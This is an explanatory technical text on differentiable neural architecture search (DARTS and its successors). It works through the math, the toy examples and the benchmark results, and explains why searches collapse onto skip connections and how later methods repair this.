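Instead of choosing one operation for an edge, DARTS calculates all eight and takes a weighted average. A softmax turns the eight numbers on the edge into shares:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp\left(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\right)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\left(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\right)}\, o(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of eight candidates. This replacement of a choice by a mixture is called a continuous relaxation.

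All the $\alpha$ values start at zero, so each of the eight operations begins with a 12.5% share and its weights get enough training early on. If one value rises to 1 while the other seven stay at zero, its share becomes 28% and the others fall to about 10% each.

Backpropagation can now calculate how the loss depends on each $\alpha$. Write $p_k$ for the share of operation $k$ on an edge, and $g_k$ for the rate at which the loss would change if $p_k$ alone rose. Then

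$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = p_k\left(g_k - \sum_m p_m g_m\right)$$

Gradient descent raises $\alpha_k$ if giving operation $k$ more weight would reduce the loss by more than the average for operations on that edge. Differentiable search gives every operation on every edge its own signal from each batch of images, whereas REINFORCE gives every choice in a child network the same reward.

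### One training step in place of a full training run

DARTS involves the same bilevel problem as any architecture search, except that continuous numbers $\alpha$ replace the discrete architecture. The goal is to find the $\alpha$ that minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha)$, where $w^*(\alpha)$ are the weights after full training.

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) compares bilevel problems to a manufacturer setting a wholesale price. The retailer orders whatever quantity earns it the most, so the manufacturer has to anticipate the order when it picks the price. In DARTS, the architecture parameters $\alpha$ correspond to the price and the network weights $w$ to the order, so a good change to $\alpha$ depends on how the weights will respond to it.

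Calculating that response exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS approximates it with a single step of gradient descent from the current weights:

$$w' = w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

Here $\xi$ is the step size. The program uses $w'$ only to calculate the gradient for $\alpha$ and then discards it. Liu and colleagues suggest setting $\xi$ to the learning rate for the weights.

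Changing $\alpha$ affects the validation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha)$ in two ways. It changes the mixture, and it also changes the training step that produced $w'$. The chain rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha) \; - \; \xi\, \nabla^2_{\alpha, w} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)\, \nabla_{w'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha)$$

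The second term contains a matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of an architecture number and a weight. For 224 architecture numbers and, say, two million weights, it would have 448 million entries. DARTS needs only the product of this matrix with a vector, and it can estimate the product without building the matrix. It moves the weights slightly in both directions along the vector,

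$$w^{\pm} = w \pm \epsilon\, \nabla_{w'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha)$$

and measures how much the training gradient for $\alpha$ changes between the two points:

$$\nabla^2_{\alpha, w} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)\, \nabla_{w'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha) \approx \frac{\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w^+, \alpha) - \nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w^-, \alpha)}{2\epsilon}$$

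This finite-difference estimate takes two extra forward passes through the network and two extra backward passes.

Setting $\xi$ to zero removes the second term and makes $w'$ equal to $w$. The search then treats the weights as if they did not depend on $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues call this the first-order version and call the full version second-order.

The complete algorithm alternates between two updates:

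1. Take a batch of training images and move $w$ one step down the gradient of the training loss.
2. Take a batch of validation images and move $\alpha$ one step down the gradient above.

For CIFAR-10, the search uses half of the 50,000 training images for the first update and the other half for the second. With batches of 64 images, it makes about 19,500 updates of each kind over 50 epochs. Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that the procedure converges, but found that it did in practice with a suitable $\xi$.

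### The approximation in a problem with two numbers

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\xi$ with a toy problem that has one weight and one architecture number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = w^2 - 2\alpha w + \alpha^2 = (w - \alpha)^2$$

The training loss is lowest when $w = \alpha$. Substituting this into the validation loss gives $(\alpha - 1)^2$, so the best architecture is $\alpha = 1$. The true gradient is $2(\alpha - 1)$.

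The search starts at $\alpha = 2$ and $w = -2$. The true gradient there is +2, so $\alpha$ should fall. But the weight is far from its trained value of 2, and DARTS sees only what one training step would do. That step gives

$$w' = -2 - \xi \times 2(-2 - 2) = -2 + 8\xi$$

The direct term of the gradient is $w' - 2$, or $-4 + 8\xi$. For the other term, take $\epsilon = 0.01$. The gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weight is $\alpha = 2$, so the two test points are −1.98 and −2.02. The training gradient for $\alpha$, which is $2(\alpha - w)$, equals 7.96 at the first point and 8.04 at the second. The estimate is therefore (7.96 − 8.04) / 0.02 = −4, and subtracting $\xi$ times this adds $4\xi$. The whole gradient is

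$$-4 + 12\xi$$

At $\xi = 0$, the weight stays at −2, so the validation loss is $1 - 4\alpha$ and its gradient is −4. This gradient has the wrong sign, so gradient descent increases $\alpha$, moving it away from the optimum. At $\xi = 0.5$, the single step takes the weight to its trained value of 2, and the gradient is the correct +2.

The value of $\xi$ also determines where the search ends up. It comes to rest when the weight has finished training, so that $w = \alpha$, and the gradient for $\alpha$ is zero. At such a point the gradient is $(1 + 2\xi)\alpha - 2$, which gives

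$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + 2\xi}$$

| $\xi$ | Gradient at the start | Final $\alpha$ | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-order) | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The first-order version settles at 2 however long it runs. The weight is fully trained there, so the error comes from ignoring that the weight would follow $\alpha$ if $\alpha$ moved.

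The toy problem is unusually favorable to the second-order version, because one step of the right size fully trains the weight. A real network needs thousands of steps. At the learning rate DARTS uses, which starts at 0.025, one step captures only a small part of how the weights would respond to a change in the architecture.

### From the mixture back to one network

At the end of the search, the program turns the mixtures into a single architecture, a step called discretization. It scores each edge by the share of its strongest operation, excluding the zero operation. It then keeps the two highest-scoring edges into each intermediate node and only the strongest nonzero operation on each of those edges. This leaves eight operations in the cell.

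The four nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of input edges, respectively, and each edge has seven possible operations, so there are 180 × 49⁴, or about 10⁹, possible cells. Pairing a normal cell with a reduction cell gives about 10¹⁸ combinations.

The zero operation is supposed to let the search remove a connection, but the final selection ignores it. *SNAS* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that DARTS's released code leaves out the zero operation because it tends to end up with the largest share. Liu and colleagues kept two edges per node to make their cells comparable with earlier ones, and this rule therefore overrides what the search found about connections.

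Discretization also changes the network drastically. When Xie and colleagues ran the released code, discretizing the mixed network without changing its weights reduced validation accuracy from 87.67% to 54.66%. The shares on many edges were still fairly even, so deleting the weaker operations removed much of the signal that later layers had been trained to use. DARTS avoids this problem by discarding the weights and training the final network from scratch. But the search never evaluates that network, so a good mixture can still lead to a poor final architecture. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and suggested making the shares gradually more uneven during the search.

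### What DARTS found

Liu and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 search four times on a small network of 8 cells and picked the best cells by validation performance. They then built a 20-cell network with more than twice as many channels and trained it for 600 epochs with cutout. For Penn Treebank, the text benchmark, they searched for a recurrent cell in a similar way, except that each node kept one input instead of two.

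| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test error | 3.00 ± 0.14% | 2.76 ± 0.09% |
| Penn Treebank test perplexity | 57.6 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-10 search, four runs | 1.5 GPU-days | 4 GPU-days |

The second-order version did better on both tasks, as the toy problem suggests it should. But the evidence is weaker than the small margins of error make it look, because the ±0.09 is the spread over ten training runs of one selected architecture and doesn't measure how much the result would vary from one search to another.

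On CIFAR-10, the 3.3-million-weight DARTS network had a test error between those of a NASNet-A network of the same size (2.65%) and the larger ENAS network (2.89%). The DARTS search used a tiny fraction of the compute that NASNet's did.

For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues stacked the CIFAR-10 cells into a network that stayed within the usual limit for phones, 600 million multiply-adds per image. Its top-1 error was 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet-A and 25.5% for AmoebaNet-A. ShuffleNet, a hand-designed network, had 26.3% error with fewer multiply-adds.

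The DARTS cell's result on Penn Treebank was the best in the paper's comparison, but the hand-designed LSTM that had nearly matched ENAS was only 0.3 points behind. The experiment also casts doubt on ENAS's reported perplexity of 55.8, because the published ENAS cell reached only 58.6 when Liu and colleagues trained it with their own settings. On WikiText-2, a larger dataset, the DARTS cell had a perplexity of 69.6, worse than the 66.0 of an ordinary well-tuned LSTM. Liu and colleagues suggested that Penn Treebank was too small for a cell found on it to transfer well.

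They also tested whether the search needs separate images for the weights and the architecture. The error rose to 4.16% when they updated $w$ and $\alpha$ in turn on all the images, and was 3.56% when they updated both at once. They attribute this to $\alpha$ overfitting the training data, as weights can. But the method was unreliable even with separate images. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, found many search spaces in which DARTS fills its cells with skip connections and produces networks that perform badly.

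### The memory problem

DARTS saves time but uses more memory. To run backpropagation, a GPU has to store the output of every operation it used. A finished DARTS cell has eight operations, but during the search the cell has 98, not counting the zero operations. Cai, Zhu and Han (2018), in *ProxylessNAS*, estimate that a search over $N$ candidates per edge needs roughly $N$ times the memory of training an ordinary network.

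DARTS searched with a small network so that the search would fit on one GPU. When Liu and colleagues searched with 20 cells, as in the final network, they had to cut the initial number of channels from 16 to 6. The resulting cell had an error of 2.88%, slightly worse than the 2.76% for the cell found with the smaller network. Searching directly on ImageNet was even harder because its images are much larger. DARTS had removed the need to train thousands of child networks, but it still depended on a proxy task.

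### Sampling operations: SNAS and GDAS

One remedy is to pick one operation at random according to its share, instead of mixing all eight. A random pick has no gradient, so SNAS and GDAS both use the Gumbel trick. For each operation, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the operation's probability. It then picks the operation with the highest total, which gives each operation exactly its assigned probability of being picked.

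A softmax can then mix the operations instead of selecting only the one with the highest total. Suppose two operations have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.0. Adding each random number to the natural log of the probability gives totals of −0.31 and 0.08, so the less likely operation has the higher total. A softmax with a temperature of 1 gives that operation a 60% share of the mixture, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 98%. Lower temperatures bring the mixture closer to a single operation, but it stays smooth enough for backpropagation.

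SNAS uses these softened choices and lowers the temperature as the search proceeds. Xie and colleagues mainly wanted to close the gap between the mixture and the final network. A search should minimize the average loss of the networks it might produce, but DARTS minimizes the loss of a single network that averages their operations. These losses differ because layers are nonlinear. If two operations with equal shares output +1 and −1, their average is 0, and a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs 0. If the network instead picks one operation at random, that layer outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5.

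Sampling operations during the search closed the accuracy gap between the search network and the discretized one. The SNAS network had a validation accuracy of 88.54% at the end of the search and 90.67% after discretization, without retraining. A network built from the best SNAS cells had 2.8 million weights and a CIFAR-10 error of 2.85%, close to DARTS's. SNAS also updates $w$ and $\alpha$ together on the same data, which had worked badly in DARTS, so using separate data for them may matter less when the search samples its operations.

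SNAS saves little memory, because a softened choice still gives every operation some weight and the GPU must compute them all. The temperature cannot be zero, since the gradient formula divides by it. *DSNAS* (2020) identifies this as the reason SNAS does not scale easily to large networks.

Dong and Yang (2019), in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, solved this part of the problem with GDAS. In the forward pass, GDAS runs only the winning operation on each edge. In the backward pass, it calculates the gradient as though the choice had been a softmax. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the GPU runs and stores only one operation per edge instead of eight, which cuts memory use about eightfold. Dong and Yang also argue that sampling keeps operations from interfering with one another. In a mixture, two operations can produce opposite values that cancel out.

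GDAS found cells that gave a CIFAR-10 error of 2.93%. When Dong and Yang designed the reduction cell by hand and searched only for the normal cell, the error was 2.82% and the network had just 2.5 million weights. Swapping reduction cells between the two networks made little difference, so the design of the reduction cell, one of the two cells these methods search for, may hardly matter.

The memory savings let GDAS run directly on ImageNet, but the results were poor. Dong and Yang had reused the settings from the small datasets and thought ImageNet might need different ones.

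### Binary gates and latency: ProxylessNAS

Cai and colleagues managed to search directly on ImageNet. Their method, ProxylessNAS, puts a gate on every path through the large network. At any moment one gate in each group is 1 and the rest are 0, so only one path is active.

The program trains the weights by sampling one path for each group and updating the weights on that path. Training the architecture numbers is harder, because the gradient for each path depends on what its operation would have output, even if its gate was closed. Calculating all those outputs would bring back the memory problem, so ProxylessNAS compares two paths at a time. Suppose four paths have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the program samples the first and third. It temporarily ignores the other two, so the sampled paths have shares of 67% and 33%. If the update changes these to 70% and 30%, the program scales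 them back to their original total of 60%, which gives 42% and 18%. The other two paths keep their shares.

Cai and colleagues also describe a way to avoid this approximation. The GPU can calculate the output of each inactive path during the backward pass, use it for the gradient and delete it before calculating the next.

ProxylessNAS can also search for networks that run fast on a particular device. Latency, the time a network takes to process an image, has no gradient with respect to the architecture, but its expected value does. If a block has a 50% chance of using an operation that takes 4 milliseconds and a 50% chance of using one that takes 10, its expected latency is 7 milliseconds. Shifting the chances to 60% and 40% lowers it to 6.4. Summing over the blocks gives a smooth quantity that the search can add to its loss:

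$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}[\text{latency}]$$

Here $\text{Loss}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, the middle term is weight decay, and $\lambda_2$ controls how much accuracy the search trades for speed. Timing every operation on a real phone would be slow, so Cai and colleagues measured 5,000 architectures on a Google Pixel 1 and used 4,000 of them to fit a model that predicts latency. The model's typical error on the other 1,000 was 0.75 milliseconds.

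The latency term made a large difference. Without it, the search had no reason to prefer cheap operations, and the network it found took 158 milliseconds per image. Cai and colleagues made that network narrower to bring the time down, but it then lost much of its accuracy:

| Network | Latency on the phone | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Searched without the latency term, then narrowed | 83 ms | 71.8% |
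| Searched with the latency term | 79 ms | 74.2% |
| Searched with REINFORCE | 78 ms | 74.6% |
| MobileNetV2, hand-designed | 75 ms | 72.0% |

REINFORCE, the reinforcement-learning rule from the first NAS paper, did slightly better than the gradient method when both trained the same gates. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient method did better, with an error of 2.08% compared with 2.30% for REINFORCE. ProxylessNAS's success therefore seems to come more from sharing weights and searching on the real task than from using gradients to choose the architecture.

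People also supplied much of the design. For ImageNet, the search started from MobileNetV2, chose among six versions of its basic block, and could skip some blocks. For CIFAR-10, it started from another hand-designed network, PyramidNet. Within those limits, the search adapted well to different hardware. The network it found for a GPU took 5.1 milliseconds on the GPU and 124 on the phone, while the network it found for the phone took 7.2 milliseconds on the GPU and 78 on the phone. Networks for the GPU were shallower and wider, with larger filters, which suit a chip that does many calculations at once.

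### Partial channels: PC-DARTS

PC-DARTS, or partially-connected DARTS, sends only some of the data through the mixture. The data inside an image network is divided into channels, each holding the output of one filter. On each edge, PC-DARTS samples some of the channels, applies all the candidate operations to them, and passes the rest on unchanged. If it samples a quarter of the channels, the stored outputs shrink to about a quarter of their former size. *G-ICSO-NAS* (2026) credits this change with making searches on larger datasets possible.

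GDAS and ProxylessNAS save resources by running fewer operations on all the data, so each update depends on which operations they sample. PC-DARTS instead compares all the operations at every step, but runs them on only part of the data.

### Differentiable search in 2025 and 2026

DARTS is still a common starting point for research. *Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation* (2026) names 13 variants. *LP-NAS* (2026) cites versions for industrial use and for recognizing eye movements, as well as a 2026 paper on preventing the collapse of DARTS's search. *G-ICSO-NAS* combines gradients with swarm optimization, in which many candidate solutions move through the search space and influence one another. *MIDAS* (2026), which searches for architectures that depend on the input, began from a reimplementation of DARTS. *SQUAD* (2026), a paper on networks that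 can stop early when an input is easy, uses the DARTS search space to explain NAS.

Researchers still disagree about how much the bilevel formulation matters. Shukla and colleagues conclude from published results that methods based on bilevel theory are generally more accurate and efficient than those that sample architectures. They have a stake in the answer because they are developing a bilevel method that makes more use of second-order information. Published results also come from different training setups and hardware, which makes such comparisons uncertain.

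*DASH* (2026) applies differentiable search to transformers to choose, for each layer, either full attention, which compares every word with the others, or a linear form that needs less computation. The search freezes all the weights and trains only the architecture numbers, $\alpha$. Because the weights don't change with $\alpha$, the second-order term disappears and the problem has only one level. A later stage adapts the weights to the final architecture.

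DASH's developers also tried updating the weights during the search, as DARTS does, and making discrete choices between operations in the forward pass, as GDAS does. Neither change consistently improved results in pilot runs, and both made the search more complicated or less stable. These were small trials on one problem, where the layers already had trained weights and the search chose between only two operations. DARTS had to choose among eight operations whose weights all started out random, so it could not have kept those weights frozen during the search.

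## Why does differentiable search often pick bad networks, and what repairs it?

DARTS can fail badly even while the mixture's validation loss improves. As the search goes on, skip connections take larger and larger shares on many edges, and the network that discretization would extract from the mixture gets worse. Researchers call this performance collapse.

A skip connection has no weights, so a cell made mostly of skip connections can learn very little. The best cell in the NAS-Bench-201 collection reaches 94.37% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. *β-DARTS* (Ye, Li et al., 2022) reports that every DARTS search there ended with a cell at 54.30%. The second-order version of DARTS did no better than the first-order one.

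A related problem is the accuracy lost at discretization, called the discretization gap. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a supernet with about 90% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images whose extracted network often scores below 20% without retraining. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) uses the two terms for the same thing, but the problems differ in practice because retraining can recover the accuracy lost in the gap but cannot fix a network that consists mostly of skip connections.

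### Simpler search spaces, worse networks

Zela and colleagues ran DARTS with its original settings on four reduced versions of its search space. Three of them, S1 to S3, contain only operations from the original space, so they should have been easier to search. The fourth, S4, includes a "noise" operation that replaces its input with random numbers, which a good search method should never select.

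The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors. For each method, Zela and colleagues ran four searches and kept the architecture that did best on validation images.

| Space | Operations on each edge | DARTS | With early stopping | With stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The two that DARTS itself rated highest | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% |
| S2 | 3×3 separable convolution, skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% |
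| S3 | The same two and "zero" | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% |
| S4 | 3×3 separable convolution, noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% |

In the first three spaces, DARTS chose skip connections on almost every edge. In the fourth, it chose noise for five of the eight operations in the normal cell. The results were also poor on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

Another test used a space of only 81 architectures, small enough to train them all and find the best one. DARTS came close to the best architecture, but around epoch 40 its choice began to get worse, even though the mixture's validation error did not rise. Zela and colleagues concluded that the architecture numbers, $\alpha$, were overfitting the validation images.

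### Sharp minima

They then looked for a way to detect the problem during a search. The validation loss forms a landscape over all possible values of $\alpha$. The search ends near the bottom of a valley, and discretization moves $\alpha$ away from there to a point where one operation on each edge has the whole share. This move barely changes the loss if the valley is wide, but raises it steeply if the valley is narrow.

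The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$, measures how narrow the valley is. For a small move $\delta$ away from the minimum $\alpha^*$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\alpha^* + \delta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\alpha^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max} \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, the loss's curvature in its most sharply curved direction. For a move of length 1, the loss can rise by at most 0.05 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.1, and by at most 0.5 if it is 1. Discretization is a large move, so the formula is only a rough guide to how much the loss will rise.

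In the failing searches, the curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ rose together with the test error of the extracted network. The correlation between the two was 0.867 across 24 architectures from S1. Searches that ended with low curvature never lost much accuracy at discretization.

The valley picture explains the immediate loss of accuracy better than the final test error, because DARTS discards the search weights and retrains the network. High curvature may only be a sign that $\alpha$ has overfitted, but it is a useful warning either way.

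#### Stopping early and regularizing more

Ordinary early stopping doesn't help here because it relies on the validation loss, which keeps improving. Zela and colleagues instead tracked $\lambda_{\max}$, averaged over five epochs. If this average rises by more than a third in five epochs, the search stops and returns the architecture from the start of that period. Averaged over three runs per setting, this lowered test error in all four search spaces on all three datasets.

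"Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search" also tested stronger regularization of the ordinary weights during the search. One version raised the weight decay to as much as 81 times its default, and another blanked out parts of the images and disabled random paths in the network. Both kept the curvature lower. The paper recommends RobustDARTS, which runs four searches with different amounts of regularization and keeps the architecture with the best validation result after a short retraining.

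A better search network does not necessarily yield a better extracted network. In a test on a different task, estimating how far each point shifts between two camera views, the strongest data augmentation raised the search network's validation error from 4.49 to 7.45 but lowered the extracted network's test error from 3.83 to 2.33.

RobustDARTS with weight decay did not always beat plain DARTS. On SVHN in space S1, its error was 4.79%, slightly worse than DARTS's 4.58%. In the full DARTS space, it made no real difference (2.95% against 2.91%) on CIFAR-10, where DARTS's developers had tuned their method, but it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01%.

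### Why skip connections gain weight

Unfair competition may explain why skip connections in particular win, which high curvature does not. The shares on an edge must add up to 100%, so one operation can gain only if others lose. At the start, a convolution has random weights and produces a useless output, while a skip connection works immediately. Xie, Chen and colleagues argue that easily trained operations gain share early, making it hard for more powerful ones to catch up. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) gives much the same account and concludes that the architecture numbers should stay close together early in the search.

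Several repairs follow from this idea. One is to train the ordinary weights for a while before $\alpha$ starts to change. Fair DARTS gives each operation an independent share, so that raising one no longer lowers the others. According to *Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation*, DARTS+ stops the search when a normal cell has two or more skip connections, or when the ranking of the $\alpha$ values has stayed the same for a set number of epochs. Ye and colleagues object that such limits may reject good networks.

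#### Skip connections help the supernet train

Another explanation is that large skip shares really do help the supernet, because skip connections make deep networks easier to train. Ye and colleagues cite a theorem about a network with convolutions, skip connections and zero operations, trained with a squared-error loss. The speed at which training reduces the loss depends on a quantity

$$\varphi \propto \sum_{i=0}^{h-2}\left[\left(\beta_{\text{conv}}^{(i,h-1)}\right)^2 \prod_{t=0}^{i-1}\left(\beta_{\text{skip}}^{(t,i)}\right)^2\right]$$

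Here $h$ is the number of layers and each $\beta$ is an operation's share on one edge. Every term contains one convolution share but can contain many skip shares. In a term with three skip shares, doubling the convolution share makes the term 4 times as large, while doubling all three skip shares makes it 64 times as large. This biases the search toward skip connections even when the final network would be better with convolutions.

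In *Λ-DARTS*, Movahedi, Adabinejad and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to all normal cells sharing one set of architecture numbers. Each update adds the gradients from cells at different depths, and these gradients favor different operations. On NAS-Bench-201, gradients from cells near the input mostly favored convolutions, while those from cells near the output favored skip connections. Gradients shrink as they travel back through a network, so the cells near the output had more influence on the shared numbers.

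They measure the disagreement with a quantity called layer alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of layers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\binom{L}{2}} \sum_{\ell < \ell'} \frac{g_\ell^{\top} g_{\ell'}}{\lVert g_\ell \rVert\, \lVert g_{\ell'} \rVert}$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shares in layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. A value of 1 means that all layers' gradients point in the same direction. In DARTS the value was always close to zero, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular gradients cannot cancel out, so $\alpha$ does not converge to a point where the layers' gradients balance. It can converge only when one operation on each edge has nearly the whole share, because the softmax then hardly responds to further changes in $\alpha$.

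#### Errors in the gradient

Xie, Chen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the approximate gradient that DARTS uses for $\alpha$. They report that even in a toy supernet, the estimated gradient can point more than 90 degrees away from the true one, so the search moves in the wrong direction.

The results on NAS-Bench-201 give this explanation mixed support. The second-order correction did not help DARTS. But iDARTS, which estimates the gradient more accurately, found cells with an average accuracy of 93.58%.

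### Judging an operation by removing it

A large skip share, whatever its cause, does damage only because DARTS treats an operation's share as a measure of how good it is. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*. For each operation on an edge, they deleted the others, trained the remaining supernet until it settled again and measured its validation accuracy. The best operation by this test was often not the one with the largest share. In S2, where the only choices are a convolution and a skip connection, the skip connection had the larger share on 12 of 14 edges, but the supernet did better with the convolution on half of the edges.

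Their explanation starts from the observation that successive layers in ResNet all refine an estimate of the same array. Swapping two layers in each stage of a trained ResNet lowered its accuracy only from 93.86% to 83.20%. In VGG, which has no skip connections, accuracy fell from 92.69% to 9.83%. The DARTS supernet behaved like ResNet, and its accuracy fell from 88.44% to 81.09% when two edges in every cell were swapped.

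Suppose, then, that every edge in a cell is estimating the same ideal array $m^*$. A skip connection offers its input $x$ as the estimate, and a convolution offers $o(x)$. If the errors of the two are uncorrelated, the mixture with the smallest error variance has shares in the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{skip}}}{p_{\text{conv}}} = \frac{\text{Var}(o(x) - m^*)}{\text{Var}(x - m^*)}$$

If the convolution's error variance is 3 and the skip connection's is 1, the skip connection should get 75% of the weight. The input $x$ is usually the better estimate of $m^*$ because it comes from the full mixture on earlier edges, while $o(x)$ comes from a single convolution. As the supernet improves, $x$ gets closer to $m^*$ and the skip connection's share grows. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the two shares widened in a real supernet as validation accuracy rose.

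The large skip share is therefore reasonable for the mixture. But the input is accurate only because convolutions elsewhere have already processed it. If the final cell keeps mostly skip connections, much of that processing is lost.

Wang and colleagues replaced the selection rule and left the search itself alone:

1. Pick an edge at random.
2. Remove each operation on it in turn, leaving the others in place, and measure the supernet's validation accuracy.
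3. Keep the operation whose removal does the most damage and delete the rest.
4. Train the supernet for five more epochs, then move on to another edge.

A similar procedure decides which two edges to keep at each node. In the full DARTS space, the average CIFAR-10 error fell from 3.00% to 2.61%. With the extra training but operations still chosen by their shares, the error was 2.85%, so more than half of the gain came from the new rule. In the S4 space, the error fell from 7.20% to 2.64%.

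They then tried the same selection without training $\alpha$, so every operation kept an equal share throughout. This matched the trained version in most of the reduced spaces and did much better on NAS-Bench-201, with an error of 6.20% against 11.89%, but it did worse in the full DARTS space, with an error of 2.87%.

### Two penalties and their results

β-DARTS and Λ-DARTS keep the original selection rule and try to make the shares more reliable. Ye and colleagues add a penalty to the validation loss for every edge:

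$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Beta}} = \log \sum_{k} e^{\alpha_k}$$

The gradient of this penalty with respect to $\alpha_k$ is operation $k$'s share. If two operations have shares of 70% and 30%, the penalty pushes the first one's $\alpha$ down more than twice as hard as the second's, which brings their shares closer together. DARTS already penalizes large values of $\alpha$, but Ye and colleagues argue that its optimizer rescales that penalty and removes much of its effect. They steadily strengthen their own penalty during the search.

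Movahedi and colleagues instead reward layer alignment while the ordinary weights are training. The exact gradient of $\Lambda$ would take too much computation, so they estimate it from two nearby points, as DARTS does for its second-order term. A second version of the reward depends mainly on whether the gradients have the same signs.

All the figures below are CIFAR-10 test errors. The S4 figures come from the best of four searches. The full-space figures are averages over several searches, except the one for plain DARTS, which comes from training one architecture repeatedly.

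| Method | What it changes | NAS-Bench-201 | S4 | Full DARTS space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, first-order | – | 45.70% | 7.20% | 3.00% |
| RobustDARTS (weight decay) | Regularization of the weights | – | 3.56% | 2.95% |
| Selection by removal | How the final operations are chosen | 11.89% | 2.64% | 2.61% |
| The same with equal shares | Also leaves $\alpha$ untrained | 6.20% | 2.58% | 2.87% |
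| β-DARTS | Penalty on the shares | 5.64% | – | 2.53% |
| Λ-DARTS | Reward for layers that agree | 5.64% | 2.46% | 2.43% |
| Best possible | – | 5.63% | – | – |

β-DARTS and Λ-DARTS have identical scores on all three NAS-Bench-201 datasets and found the same cell in every run. It is almost the best in the collection, so this benchmark cannot separate them. Avoiding the collapse there is also not very hard. GDAS, which samples operations instead of mixing them, had an error of 6.39%.

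In the full DARTS space, the differences between methods are all small. With cells found by searching on CIFAR-10, Movahedi and colleagues reach 83.85% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and β-DARTS reaches 83.76%, a gap of 0.09 points that is well within the variation between runs. Movahedi and colleagues claim a large margin by comparing their result with 83.48%, which β-DARTS reached using cells found by searching on CIFAR-100.

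More recent papers take similar approaches. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* regularizes the architecture numbers, as β-DARTS does. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* looks for flat minima, as Zela and colleagues did. Its developers present it as an addition to existing differentiable methods and say that it generally improves them.

### Which explanation fits best

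The strongest evidence supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the shares in an ordinary DARTS search do not measure how useful an operation is. They changed only how the final operations were chosen, with some retraining along the way, and this removed most of the error on NAS-Bench-201 and in S4. The supernets that had seemed to fail therefore still contained good networks. The new selection rule worked without any attempt to reduce curvature, which suggests that high curvature is a symptom of the problem.

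The selection rule explains only part of the problem. On NAS-Bench-201, leaving $\alpha$ untrained roughly halved the remaining error, so training $\alpha$ must also have harmed the shared weights. The shares can be a good guide if something stops skip connections from taking over. β-DARTS and Λ-DARTS choose operations by their shares and find nearly the best cell.

The early advantage of skip connections seems to be only a small part of the cause. In one test, Ye and colleagues started with a strong penalty and reduced it to zero by the end of the search. Accuracy was 54.30%, the same as with no penalty. When the penalty fell only from 25 to 15, accuracy was 93.31%. The pressure toward skip connections evidently lasts throughout the search, as expected if they keep helping the supernet train.

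### Do the repairs work elsewhere?

The repairs carry over to other datasets. Cells that β-DARTS found on CIFAR-10 reached 76.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for the original DARTS cells, although the β-DARTS network was also larger (5.5 million weights versus 4.7 million). RobustDARTS improved results on the camera task and lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank from 58.64 to 57.59, though in a single repetition. β-DARTS's penalty also improved another DARTS variant in all three search spaces of the NAS-Bench-1Shot1 benchmark, which contain between 6,240 and 363,648 architectures.

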